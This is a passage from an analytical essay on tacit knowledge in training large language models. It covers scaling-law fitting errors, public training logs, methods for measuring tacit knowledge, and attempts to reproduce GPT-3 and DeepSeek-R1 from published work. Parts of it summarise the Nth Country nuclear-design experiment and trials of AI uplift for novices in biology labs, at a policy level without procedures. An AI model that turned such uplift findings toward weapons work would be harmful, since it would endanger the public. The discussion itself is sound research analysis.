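### How far to trust a fitted formula

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the original Chinchilla results from a published graph and found that the printed formula did not fit them. The program that fitted the formula had stopped too early, and the original team had rounded the constants enough to bias the predictions. Margins of error as narrow as those stated would have required more than 600,000 experiments, but the original team had probably run fewer than 500. The replication team's corrected fit agreed with the other two methods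 in the original paper.

Other gaps proved harmless. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) calculated the number of parameters in each of the 50 models from its published dimensions. The standard calculation disagreed with the reported figure for every model, by up to 15.2 per cent, but the recommended ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter whichever figures they used. A reader of the original paper could hardly have known that these errors, unlike the rounding, were safe to ignore.

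Constants fitted in one study can also be misleading when reused in another. An earlier study extended the formula to cover repeated training on the same text, but took its basic constants from Hoffmann's experiments instead of its own. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) refitted those constants to the earlier study's own runs, which changed the recommendation from smaller models and more repetition to larger models.

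Many laboratories find the best model size by fitting a parabola to the losses at each budget, although the true curve is lopsided. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied this shortcut to Meta's published results for Llama 3. It recommended about 60 per cent too much text, which would waste 6.5 per cent of the training budget, or about $1.4 million. The researchers released a program that fits the whole formula instead, so other teams can avoid the mistake without studying it.

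Even a careful fit may leave the forecast uncertain. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four published sets of training results. For each set, they looked for other versions of the formula that fit the data at least as well as the one a standard procedure had chosen. When they extended these versions to 300 times the largest training budget in the data, the estimates of how much computing a given loss would take differed by a factor of 14 in one set and 146 in another. Part of the difference arose because the standard procedure had not found the best fit, but in an artificial example, two versions within 1 per cent of the best fit still differed 75-fold. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the Chinchilla formula's forecasts got worse as the gap between small and large runs grew.

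By contrast, the open research project Marin used a scaling law to forecast the final loss of its largest Delphi model, and published the forecast before training the model. The model had 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one of the smaller models, the forecast was within 0.2 per cent of the actual loss, although the runs behind it used 300 times less computing.

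One of the four sets of results that Mlodozeniec and Frei examined appears to be Marin's. If so, the same data that produced an accurate forecast would also have supported some bad ones. A single success cannot show how often the method fails, but Marin's recipe may also have made its models easier to predict. Porian and colleagues had found that losses followed a smooth curve only when they tuned the settings for each model size. The formula still requires some of the skill it appears to replace, because its forecasts are useful only if someone has trained the small models well.

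Marin published that part too, as code and a list of constants. For example, the recipe multiplies the learning rate by (2.5/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens in billions. At 600 billion tokens, this correction alone cuts the rate to about a fifth of its uncorrected value. The recipe also uses a version of Adam that holds the overall size of each layer's weights fixed, so there is no weight decay to set.

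### Guides and public logs

Marin's account of training its 8-billion-parameter model is more like a diary than a research paper. After 2.7 trillion tokens, Marin got access to a larger group of chips and raised the batch size by half to make better use of them. At 3.78 trillion, the main data set was running low, so the team began to lower the learning rate and mixed in better text, following another open project. The team then found it had more time, so it raised the learning rate again, switched to a different mixture, and continued to 11.1 trillion tokens before time ran short and it lowered the rate once more.

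Most of the bends in the final learning-rate curve had to do with chips, data and the calendar, so a team in other circumstances would not need to copy them. Someone who saw only the curve might look for a technical reason behind each one.

The log of the 32-billion-parameter model also records why its batch size fell from 8,192 sequences to 7,680 at step 18,500 and went back up at step 21,010. During that period, Marin had three groups of chips instead of four, and 8,192 is not divisible by three.

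Pictures of loss spikes may be less useful than they seem, judging by the same log. The larger model had many more spikes than the smaller one, and the team, which worked in public, got plenty of advice. Some people said the run was doomed, others hedged, and others thought the spikes looked acceptable, though they could all see the same curve. Either learning to read a curve takes more than examples, or some of the advisers were less skilled at it than they thought.

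Guides such as Hugging Face's playbook try to turn such experience into lessons other teams can use, but general advice is easier to write than the details. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, explicitly tries to express tacit knowledge, and opens with the warning that "a lot of this is vibes". It lists what a team needs before a larger model will reliably be a better one: a suitable training objective, rich data, a numerically stable design, a good training algorithm and reliable infrastructure. The author thinks infrastructure is often the hardest in practice, because researchers have mostly solved the others. A newcomer could use this as a checklist, but an item such as careful scheduling of the learning rate and batch size is mainly a reminder to people who already know how to do it.

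There is some evidence that readers can use open recipes. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* describes how one researcher reproduced the main stages of training that follow pretraining, including reinforcement learning, within weeks. The researcher used a single computing node and a recipe based mainly on Hugging Face's SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. This is a company's account of its own work, and the researcher may have already had plenty of experience. The reproduction also left out pretraining, where thousands of chips have to work together.

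Readers have also found mistakes. Besiroglu and colleagues had no table of the numbers behind one graph, so they recovered the results by measuring the positions of its dots. Several later studies of the Chinchilla formula used those results, and Czech and colleagues had to do the same with a graph in Meta's Llama 3 report. Marin now publishes the data behind its graphs, with links to the original logs.

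### Whether skill is only too expensive to write down

In 2000 the economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray challenged the idea that much knowledge is inherently tacit. They argued that people leave most so-called tacit knowledge unwritten because writing it down would cost more than it is worth. They also pointed out that experts who seem to work by feel may have absorbed a manual so thoroughly that they no longer open it. For example, an engineer who instinctively lowers the learning rate for a wider model might have learned to do so from *Tensor Programs V*.

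On this view, people would be expected to write down more as training runs become more expensive. Czech's 6.5 per cent error costs $65 on a $1,000 run, too little to justify spending a month on a better method. On a run the size of Llama 3's, it costs over a million dollars. Large companies also have more staff to train and more runs over which to spread the cost of recording what they learn. Microsoft, for example, invests in the process as well as the model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the aim as "building a hill-climbing machine", meaning a system of experiments, training methods and infrastructure that keeps producing better models.

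However, a company that writes its methods down for its own staff has no such reason to publish them. The knowledge is then no longer tacit inside the company, but it has become what Collins calls concealed knowledge, which outsiders get only if someone leaks it or leaves. The economic argument is therefore a reason to expect leading companies to depend less on particular experts, but it is little help in predicting how fast rivals will catch up.

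The sociologists reply that a text is never enough by itself. Collins argues that anything people can put into words still rests on abilities they cannot fully explain, such as understanding the language. A second manual explaining how to read the first would have the same problem. This is true but has limited importance here, because competent programmers everywhere share most of the unstated abilities needed to follow a training guide, just as the Moscow and Glasgow physicists shared the general habits of their trade.

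A stronger objection is that nobody can work out the cost of writing down something they have not noticed. In 2020 OpenAI could have paid its researchers to document every detail of their scaling experiments, and the warm-up length would still have looked like one unimportant number among many. The researchers did not know that this number mattered, and finding out took hundreds of new training runs. Economists could count those runs as part of the cost of codification, but that cost would then include research whose outcome nobody can foresee.

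The economists seem mostly right about methods that have been in use for some years. People have written down the learning-rate rule, the scaling formula and their main pitfalls, and others have turned them into software. The economists' account fits new methods less well.

### The race between old skills and new methods

New tacit skills keep appearing, as Collins expected, and training methods change fast enough to make this a practical problem. Yang's rule originally covered changes in width. As mixtures of experts became more common, researchers had to test whether the rule also held for them. As teams run short of fresh text and repeat what they have, they need formulas that account for repetition. Marin's recipe removes one troublesome setting but relies on a new algorithm that few people have experience with.

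The goals of training also change. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* points out that clear scaling laws exist only for the loss on a fixed kind of text. Companies now want models that can prove new theorems or build whole programs. Examples of such work are rare on the internet, so companies have to either pay people to produce them or generate them artificially, and they have no formula comparable to Hoffmann's for choosing which examples to use.

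People often find a remedy quickly, but the explanation takes years. Meta's engineers had a rule for choosing restart points within two months. But it took three years to find out how much the learning-rate rule depended on weight decay, and four to explain the gap between the two scaling laws. Google's engineers were skipping batches to get past loss spikes by 2022, but researchers didn't trace one kind of spike to rounding until 2026. These examples include only problems that researchers eventually explained, so the typical delay may be longer.

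AI agents might shorten the delay between using a training method and explaining it by running the missing experiments and writing up the results. Until they do, teams at the frontier will use some methods that nobody can explain yet, and will depend on people who have seen those methods fail. A team that only wants to match a model from three or four years ago can find many of the explanations in print.

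## How researchers have tried to measure tacit knowledge

Researchers usually detect tacit knowledge by looking for what written documents leave out, as Collins did by studying laser laboratories that had only papers to work from.

An attempt to reproduce a model can fall short for reasons other than missing tacit knowledge. Suppose a company reads everything a rival has published about a model, trains its own version and gets a worse one. The rival may have kept part of its method secret, or the company may have had fewer chips or poorer data. The company may also have been unlucky, since training runs don't repeat exactly. Tacit knowledge can explain only the part of the gap that these factors don't, and nobody knows how much of it they explain.

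A good measurement would hold secrecy, money and luck fixed. Each of the methods below manages part of that.

### Asking the engineers

The cheapest method is to ask the people who do the work. In 1995 the business scholars Udo Zander and Bruce Kogut published a survey of engineers who knew the history of 35 major Swedish innovations. The engineers rated how well statements described each product's manufacturing. Some statements concerned codifiability, such as whether somebody could write a useful manual for the process. Others concerned teachability, such as whether new staff could learn the work quickly.

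Zander and Kogut compared engineers' ratings of manufacturing capabilities with how soon the company had transferred the manufacturing elsewhere and how soon a competitor had imitated the product. Companies transferred a capability sooner if their engineers rated it easy to codify and teach, but these ratings did not predict imitation well. Competitors imitated sooner when knowledge of the manufacturing process was already common in the industry, and later when the innovator kept improving the product or the process.

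This fits the distinction between tacit and concealed knowledge, because a competitor never sees the manual. The finding about continual improvement probably applies to the leading AI companies too.

The survey was small and covered only innovations that had succeeded. A more basic problem is that engineers can't report a habit they haven't noticed. In 2020, for example, OpenAI's researchers could not have reported in a survey how much the length of their warm-up mattered. A survey measures what people believe about their skill, and is likely to miss knowledge they don't realise they have.

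### Physicists with only public information

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment to test whether a few capable people could design a credible nuclear weapon without secret information. It hired young physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapons design. Three took part, though not all for the whole time.

They could use anything in the open literature. When they wanted to do an experiment, they described it to the laboratory's staff, who told them what the result would have been. They finished a design in 1966 after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory's experts judged it credible.

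The experiment dealt with secrecy better than the histories of national programmes could, because the physicists had no spy's papers and no former designer on the team. It is good evidence that people could produce a basic design on paper without learning from a designer in person. Nobody built the weapon, though, so the experiment did not test machinists' skills or the coordination that Sims describes. The physicists also got reliable answers to their questions from experienced staff, without having to make any apparatus work. There was only one team and no comparison group, so the result may have been partly due to the ability of the people Livermore happened to choose.

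### Novices in biology laboratories

Biology laboratories are a natural place to look for tacit knowledge because the work depends on manual skill. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) describes an argument by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of the research organisation RAND that governments and AI companies should stop relying on tacit knowledge as a safeguard against biological weapons. Brent and McKelvey propose dividing it into separate capabilities, many of which an AI model might be able to explain in words. Part of their evidence is the case of a terrorist with no scientific training who taught himself difficult technical work from online sources. His case can show that this is possible, but not how many people try it and fail.

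A randomised trial can estimate how often people succeed. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site recruited 153 novices to attempt a series of real laboratory tasks, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet with AI models. About four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with about five without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the AI group's success rate was about 1.4 times that of the other group, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

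*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by contrast, tested work on a screen and reports that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The tests used different people and tasks, so they are hard to compare directly, but the difference fits the idea that written advice helps more with answering questions than with handling equipment.

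Random assignment in the Active Site trial controls for luck better than any case study. But the novices also lacked general laboratory training, and some may have needed more time rather than more skill. Both groups had only explicit advice. A third group, working beside an experienced scientist, would have shown how much personal contact adds. The models tested are now out of date, and the trial can't show how much better newer ones would do.

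### Counting attempts

Collins suggested a way to report a skill without describing it. An expert who can't explain how to get the right amount of grease on a thread can still report how many tries it took. He calls this a second-order measure of skill, an idea he had developed with Trevor Pinch and Larry Carbone in a 1996 article.

His sample wording for a scientific paper describes a result that first took 17 months and around 165 runs, at about a day each. A new sample now takes around seven two-hour runs, though it may take anywhere from one to 13. The number of runs has fallen by a factor of about 24, and the work for each new sample from months to about 14 hours.

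A newcomer with no help might expect to need something like the 165 runs, and would know not to give up after 20. The seven runs show that the measurement stays difficult even for someone who has mastered it. Collins thought scientists would hesitate to publish such figures because, under current conventions, admitting difficulty looks like weakness.

The fall from 165 runs to seven does not show how much of the skill is tacit. During the early runs the experimenters were learning facts as well as developing manual skill, and some of those facts, such as which kind of thread works best, can be stated in a sentence. The remaining seven runs may be a better guide to skill, although some of them may be due to differences between samples.

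The same is true of model training. Porian and colleagues needed a large search to find good settings for their scaling experiments, but they have now published what they learned. A task can therefore take a lot of work the first time simply because nobody has discovered the explanation yet.

### Total spending against the final run

Few AI developers publish the number of attempts behind a model, but the money spent on computing gives a rough substitute:

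R = total spending on computing / cost of the final training run

If R is 1, the team trained the model once and spent nothing on experiments. If R is 4, it spent three dollars on experiments, failed runs and other work for every dollar spent on the final run.

Outside estimates put the total cost of GPT-3 at about $49 million, including $12 million for the final run. For OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to match GPT-3, the estimates are about $6 million and $1.7 million. By these estimates, the total was 4.1 times the cost of the final run for GPT-3 and 3.5 times for OPT-175B. The lower ratio might suggest that Meta needed fewer experiments because OpenAI had gone first.

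The estimates don't show this, because their totals are not based on the companies' accounts. The estimates assume that a project spends two to five times the cost of its final run, a range based on judgement and one expert's opinion. This assumption largely determines the ratio. The Meta model was much cheaper overall, but mainly because it used newer chips.

About a third of the recorded computing for GPT-NeoX-20B, a smaller model from the independent research group EleutherAI, went on preliminary work. The project therefore used about 1.5 times as much computing as the final training run alone (R ≈ 1.5). Stella Biderman, one of the leading contributors, considered this exceptionally low, since the team had already trained similar smaller models and had probably been a bit lucky. The case suggests that experience lowers the ratio, though the computing used to gain that experience may be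 counted in an earlier project's budget.

Newer figures come from MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares these figures with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

| Developer | Period of spending | Research and development computing | Share spent on final runs | R |
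|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |

The Chinese totals come from the companies' own documents, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. For each model, they divided the amount of arithmetic by the chips' speed, allowed for idle time, and assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. One video model, Hailuo 02, made up about 40 per cent of MiniMax's training total and could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the final runs' share of MiniMax's spending falls to about 12 per cent and R rises to about 8. That value of R is too high because the total still includes the research spending on Hailuo.

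These ratios are also broader than those for GPT-3 and OPT-175B, because they cover everything a company spent on research computing in a year, including basic research, generating artificial training data and training models it never released. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so the ratios would probably be lower if they were measured in arithmetic operations instead of dollars.

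If knowledge spread easily, companies behind the frontier could skip many experiments and would have a lower R. MiniMax fits this prediction. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, a way of learning from a leader without repeating its research. Z.ai fits the prediction less well. Epoch AI interprets both companies' heavy spending on experiments as a sign that the leaders' ideas don't spread well enough to make such experiments unnecessary.

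That seems right but incomplete, because the missing ideas could just as easily be secrets as tacit skills, and some of the experiments were presumably attempts at something new. The ratio is also ambiguous as a measure of skill, since a better team makes fewer mistakes, which lowers R, but may also have more ideas worth testing, which raises it. R helps estimate how much a newcomer should budget beyond the final run. It would be a better measure of tacit knowledge if companies recorded which experiments only rediscovered what another team already knew.

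### Speed records with graded hints

Another approach is to vary the documents and see how the results change. The NanoGPT speedrun makes this possible for model training. In this public competition, people try to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, competitors cut the time from 45 minutes to under three and published the code behind every record.

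Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned 19 of these improvements into tests for AI agents. An agent gets the code for one record and has to match the next. It may get no hint at all, or one or more of three kinds: pseudocode, which is an outline of the program in something close to plain English; a description of the changes in prose; or a short paper about them. The score is the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovers:

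Share recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

For example, the third record introduced Muon, a new training algorithm, and cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. An agent that was given a hint and reached 28.8 minutes would save 2.6 of those 6.5 minutes and score 40 per cent. An agent that matched the new record would score 100 per cent, and one that made the program slower would get a negative score.

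The team tested four models with five ways of searching for a solution. Without hints, every agent recovered less than 20 per cent on average. OpenAI's o3-mini produced most of the best results with hints.

| Hint given to o3-mini | Average share recovered, across the five search methods |
|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 40–43% |
| Description | 16–26% |
| Short paper | 12–25% |
| Pseudocode and description | 27–38% |
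| All three | 24–46% |

Zhao and colleagues wanted to know how well AI agents could reproduce research. Even with all the hints, the agents recovered less than half of the skill behind a record. Zhao and colleagues did not claim that the rest is tacit, and their data support that inference poorly.

Zhao and colleagues had an AI model draft the short papers used as hints and told it to include the pseudocode, so a paper should have contained at least as much information as the pseudocode alone. Yet o3-mini did much worse with the paper. The agent apparently had trouble using the information in the paper, since missing information would not explain why a fuller document lowered the score.

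Another result is consistent with this. One record relied on a programming tool that may have been too new to appear in the models' training data. When the researchers added an article explaining the tool with examples, o3-mini's score on that record fell from 10 per cent to 6 per cent.

The agents' errors also accumulated. When o3-mini had to build on its own earlier code instead of the human record, it recovered about 60 per cent of the first speed-up, about 20 per cent of the second and none of the third. A human newcomer who misunderstands an early step can have similar problems, but Zhao and colleagues didn't give the same hints to human programmers, so we can't compare the two.

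The models in that study are now well over a year old, but related tests provide more recent evidence. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists a score of 9.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 on NanoGPT-Bench, which measures how much of five months of human progress an agent can recover with a fixed amount of computing. Agents have also set new records, through small improvements for which nobody had written a hint. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that cut the record time from 96.8 seconds to 95.2, mostly by making the code use the chips' memory more efficiently. It was the third AI system to improve the record.

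Newer models' training data may also include the old records, so a future agent that scores 100 per cent might have understood the hint or remembered the answer.

### Reproducing papers from scratch

A speedrun hint describes a change to a working program. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task, in which an agent gets a research paper and has to write all the code and reproduce the results. The benchmark uses 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference in 2024 and bars agents from seeing the original code. With help from the papers' authors, the researchers divided the work into 8,316 small requirements, such as whether the code used the right settings or whether a result matched. An AI judge marks each one as passed or failed, and the score is a weighted average.

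The best agent in the main test, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 per cent. For comparison, the team recruited eight people who had a doctorate in machine learning or were studying for one. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts reached 41.4 per cent after 48 hours of work, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6 per cent. o1 led at first, but its score mostly stopped rising after an hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day.

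The human score suggests that tacit knowledge does not explain the whole shortfall from 100 per cent. The researchers were capable and worked in their own field, but they had limited time and a single chip. Even the original authors' code would probably not get full marks, because it was often incomplete or had bugs. The judge also makes mistakes.

*PaperBench* records some of the details that papers leave out. Its creators asked the papers' authors to clarify unclear points and gave every agent a list of the answers. The authors could evidently write these details down when asked, so they had omitted them because they didn't realize readers needed them or because they lacked space. If the team had withheld the list from half the agents, the difference in scores would have shown how much the missing details mattered.

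Scores on reproduction tests have risen a good deal since then. LLM Stats' *PaperBench* page lists 63.5 per cent for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, although this may refer to an easier version of the test that marks only the code. o1 scored 43.4 per cent on that version, compared with a best score of about 26 per cent on the full test. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites the early comparison with humans as an example of a result that models have since surpassed, and cautions that an older model's score is a poor guide to what a newer one can do.

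*PAPERBENCHX* (October 2026) presents a separate benchmark based on papers from several sciences. GPT-6 Astra met 59 per cent of the requirements on average, but scored above 90 per cent on only 13 of 93 tasks. It did better at modelling and at running the work (73 and 69 per cent) than at validation (53 per cent). Experience should help with judging whether a result is right, so a lack of tacit knowledge might explain part of that difference. But mistakes in the earlier stages would also lower the validation score.

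*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports that papers on language were the hardest to replicate and that every agent tested did worse on more recent papers. Collins's theory would predict the second result, since people have had less time to notice and write down what matters in new work. The researchers suspect simpler reasons: the models' training data contained less about recent papers, and recent work is harder to shrink to fit the test's limit of one hour on one chip.

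### How the methods compare

| Method | What it holds constant | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of engineers | The questions and the rating scale | Skill that can be written down from skill that people wrongly think can be |
| Nth Country Experiment | Access to secrets, which nobody had | The value of public documents from the ability of one small team |
| Trials of novices | Equipment and time, with luck evened out by random assignment | Lack of specific know-how from lack of general training |
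| Counting attempts | The goal | Practice from the discovery of facts that others could read |
| Spending ratio | Very little | Relearning what others know from new research |
| Speedrunning benchmark | Starting code, chips and target | Missing information from an agent's failure to use it |
| PaperBench | The paper, the authors' clarifications and the marking scheme | Gaps in the paper from lack of time or ability |

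The two benchmarks control the conditions most tightly. They also improve on the laser study because the original code is public, so researchers can check it for anything a document left out. But an AI agent's failures don't reliably show what a human expert would need to be told. The spending ratio describes real companies building large models, but almost none of the conditions are controlled.

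None of these methods varied personal contact, although contact defines tacit knowledge. A more direct test would give two groups of equally experienced engineers the same documents, code and chips, and let one group also spend a week with the people who did the original work. With enough groups, the average difference in their results would measure what contact adds. To separate tacit knowledge from facts missing from the documents, researchers could give a third group a transcript of everything said during the visits.

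This would be easy to try with the speedrun, since each attempt takes minutes and everyone agrees on what counts as success. But the speedrun would not cover skills that matter only when training on thousands of chips, such as deciding what to do about a loss spike midway through a long run. The closest thing to an experiment on those skills is a comparison of companies and research groups with different levels of experience that tried to build the same kind of large model.

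## What happened when teams tried to reproduce published models

Several teams have tried to match another team's model using only what that team had published, without the model's parameters. Companies were not randomly assigned to these projects, and a project may finish late only because it started late. To interpret the results, it helps to know what the first team published, whether the second team had contact with the first, and when the second team began work.

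### GPT-3

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 but did not release the parameters or the training software. In a 2022 study for the think tank Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier traced how the ability to build similar models had spread. Meta's team was the first that set out to reproduce GPT-3 and succeeded, publishing OPT-175B about 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, within seven months of that paper but did not announce it until December 2021.

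Cottier estimated that Meta's project took only 78 days, and the paper came out about four months after training ended. On those figures, Meta did not start until about 16 months into the 23-month period, so most of that time was not spent learning a difficult craft.

Starting late also made the work easier, because other people had by then published part of what OpenAI had kept to itself. In April 2021 researchers published methods for dividing a model across thousands of chips, and Nvidia's free Megatron-LM software let other teams use them. Meta's engineers built on that software, as did the teams behind several similar models. Sid Black, who did the most to train one of those models, had complaints about the software but called it "really fast".

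Cottier put the core teams at about 25 people for GPT-3 and 11 for OPT-175B. The 11 presumably include the five engineers Susan Zhang described and people who evaluated the model.

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, so the two labs had some contact. Irving told Cottier that people at DeepMind began to scale up language models soon after he arrived, before the GPT-3 paper, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier guessed that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work by about six months, with a range of one to 18 months.

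The independent group EleutherAI also set out to reproduce GPT-3, using chips that the cloud company CoreWeave provided for free. It released a model with 20 billion parameters instead of 175 billion, and Cottier counted this as an unsuccessful attempt. One participant replied that the group had chosen to stop. If so, the case is poor evidence that the group lacked skill, although people may choose to stop partly because the next step looks too expensive.

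EleutherAI may have been held back less by a lack of skill than by not knowing that a smaller model trained on more text would make better use of its computing. Cottier used the scaling formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in March 2022 to find the least computation needed to match GPT-3's predicted loss. He found that a model with about 15 billion parameters, trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens, would take about 1.05 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, a third of what GPT-3 had used. By his estimate, EleutherAI's model had used 9.3 × 10²². The group therefore had nearly enough computing to match GPT-3, if it had known to train this way and had collected that much text. These figures are rough, partly because the formula's printed constants were slightly wrong.

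### The price of inexperience

Cottier also estimated how much more an inexperienced team would pay. Renting Nvidia's A100 chips for as many operations as GPT-3 used would have cost about $0.82 million if the chips ran at top speed and the team made no mistakes. The real cost depends on three other numbers:

Total cost = $0.82 million × R × D / U

R is again the ratio of total spending to the cost of the final run, D is the share of the list price that the team pays for its chips, and U is the share of the chips' top speed that the team achieves.

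| | Leading laboratory | Small team |
|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 5 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| U | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Total cost | $1.0 million | $8.6 million |

The small team pays almost nine times as much. A factor of about two comes from the difference in chip prices, which has little to do with skill. The other factor of about four comes from extra experiments, failed runs and slower software.

Cottier's own figures were about $2 million for a leading laboratory and $10 million for four people with two years' collective experience of training models with billions of parameters, or six months each on average. He was 70 per cent confident in these conclusions and acknowledged that his model was too simple.

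He concluded that access to computing was the largest barrier and expertise the second largest. As far as he could tell, every publicly known model like GPT-3 came from a company with more than $10 million or from a partnership with one. It is hard to separate the effects of money and skill in this pattern, because rich companies also employ the experienced engineers. For example, French public agencies paid about €3 million for the computing behind a model called BLOOM, but staff at Hugging Face seem to have led the work. The cost estimate supports his conclusion more directly, since it implies that a team with some experience could use money to make up for the expertise it lacked.

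### From OpenAI's o1 to DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before answering. OpenAI had told American officials that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, according to The Washington Times (2025). DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, about four months later, in January 2025.

OpenAI had not explained how it trained o1, so DeepSeek could not follow a published method when it trained R1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computing as o1, though its figure for o1 is largely a guess. Several other companies also released reasoning models within months. They may have worked out the method themselves, heard about it from people who knew, or learned from o1's answers.

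DeepSeek was more open than OpenAI had been. It released R1's parameters and a report on its training, but other researchers still had trouble repeating its reinforcement learning.

### How a ByteDance team closed the gap

The best-documented attempt is *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong. The team started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek had also used. After DeepSeek's training, the model scored 47 per cent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school contest with 30 problems. With the team's plain version of DeepSeek's algorithm, it scored only 30 per cent.

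The algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each question and compares them with one another. An answer with reward r gets an advantage of

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The ByteDance team used groups of 16, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If four of the 16 are right, the average reward is −0.5. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong answer has one of −0.58.

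The team added five fixes, one after another. The first dealt with answers that ran past the maximum length, which the software cut off and penalised even if the reasoning so far was sound. Leaving these answers out of the training raised the score from 30 to 36. This looks like mismatched salience, because someone who had chosen a generous limit would hardly think to mention what happened to the few answers that exceeded it.

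Another fix changed how far one update could move the probability of a token. The usual limit is 20 per cent in either direction, so a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. Unlikely tokens therefore had little chance to become more likely, and the model soon wrote nearly identical answers to the same question. Raising the upper limit to 28 per cent increased the score from 36 to 38. If DeepSeek used an unusual limit without reporting it, this was concealed rather than tacit knowledge, since it could have been stated as one number.

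The team then brought back a milder penalty for length. It starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to a full point at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. The score rose from 38 to 41. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether its engineers did something similar and left it out of their report, or whether the ByteDance team invented something new.

The smallest gain, from 41 to 42, came from giving every token equal weight, which also made training more stable. GRPO averages first over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. Under GRPO's weighting, the model learned too little from long, careful reasoning and got too little correction for long stretches of gibberish. This case is closest to unrecognised knowledge, because the formula was public but its effect is easy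 to miss when answers are short.

For the last fix, which raised the score from 42 to 50, the team discarded any question whose 16 answers were all right or all wrong, and drew new questions until the batch was full. Every advantage is zero for such a question, so the model learns nothing from it. As the model improves, it gets more questions completely right, so without the fix less of each batch is useful. Anyone could have worked out the problem from the published formula, but this is another case of mismatched salience, because a newcomer would not have known how much the problem mattered.

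The measured gains are imprecise. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so three of the five gains amounted to less than one problem. The team averaged 32 attempts at the test, which reduces the effect of random variation in the model's answers but not of variation between training runs. A fix might also have helped more or less if the team had added it at a different point. The final model beat DeepSeek's in half as many training steps, so the two teams probably did not use the same recipe.

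Even so, the case differs sharply from the TEA laser, which no laboratory in Collins's study had built from written sources alone. The ByteDance team matched DeepSeek's result about two months after the report, and in its acknowledgements it thanked only colleagues at ByteDance. Engineers at two Chinese companies may well have talked informally, but nothing suggests that anyone from DeepSeek taught the ByteDance team. The team also had a clear target and plenty of computing power, and it could try a change, see the score and try again.

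Yu and colleagues published their code, their 17,000 training problems and some advice on monitoring a training run. They say, for example, that the model's answers should slowly become more varied, and that a rising reward on the training problems is a poor guide to accuracy on new ones. They also warn that changes often have different effects from those careful analysis would suggest. A reader can therefore copy the five fixes but would still need experiments to find more.

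### Where DeepSeek's staff had trained

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 whose affiliations they found, more than half (111) had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions, and about a quarter (49) had some link with an American one. Of those 49, 31 had spent only a year in the United States. If people could learn frontier training only from those who already do it, many of these researchers should have come from the leading American laboratories.

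The full author list is not the best group to look at, because it includes people who labelled data or worked on business and legal compliance. They made up about a quarter of the people listed on the report for V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1. Zegart and Johnston also looked at the 31 people who had written all five papers. Half of the 28 whose careers were known had spent time abroad, and eight had American affiliations.

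However, researchers who spent time abroad did not necessarily have contact with a leading laboratory, and a year at an American university some time ago would not have taught them how OpenAI trained o1. The American institutions in the study include Google but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. The one person linked to Google appears to work there now, so they may have taken any knowledge out of DeepSeek instead of bringing it in.

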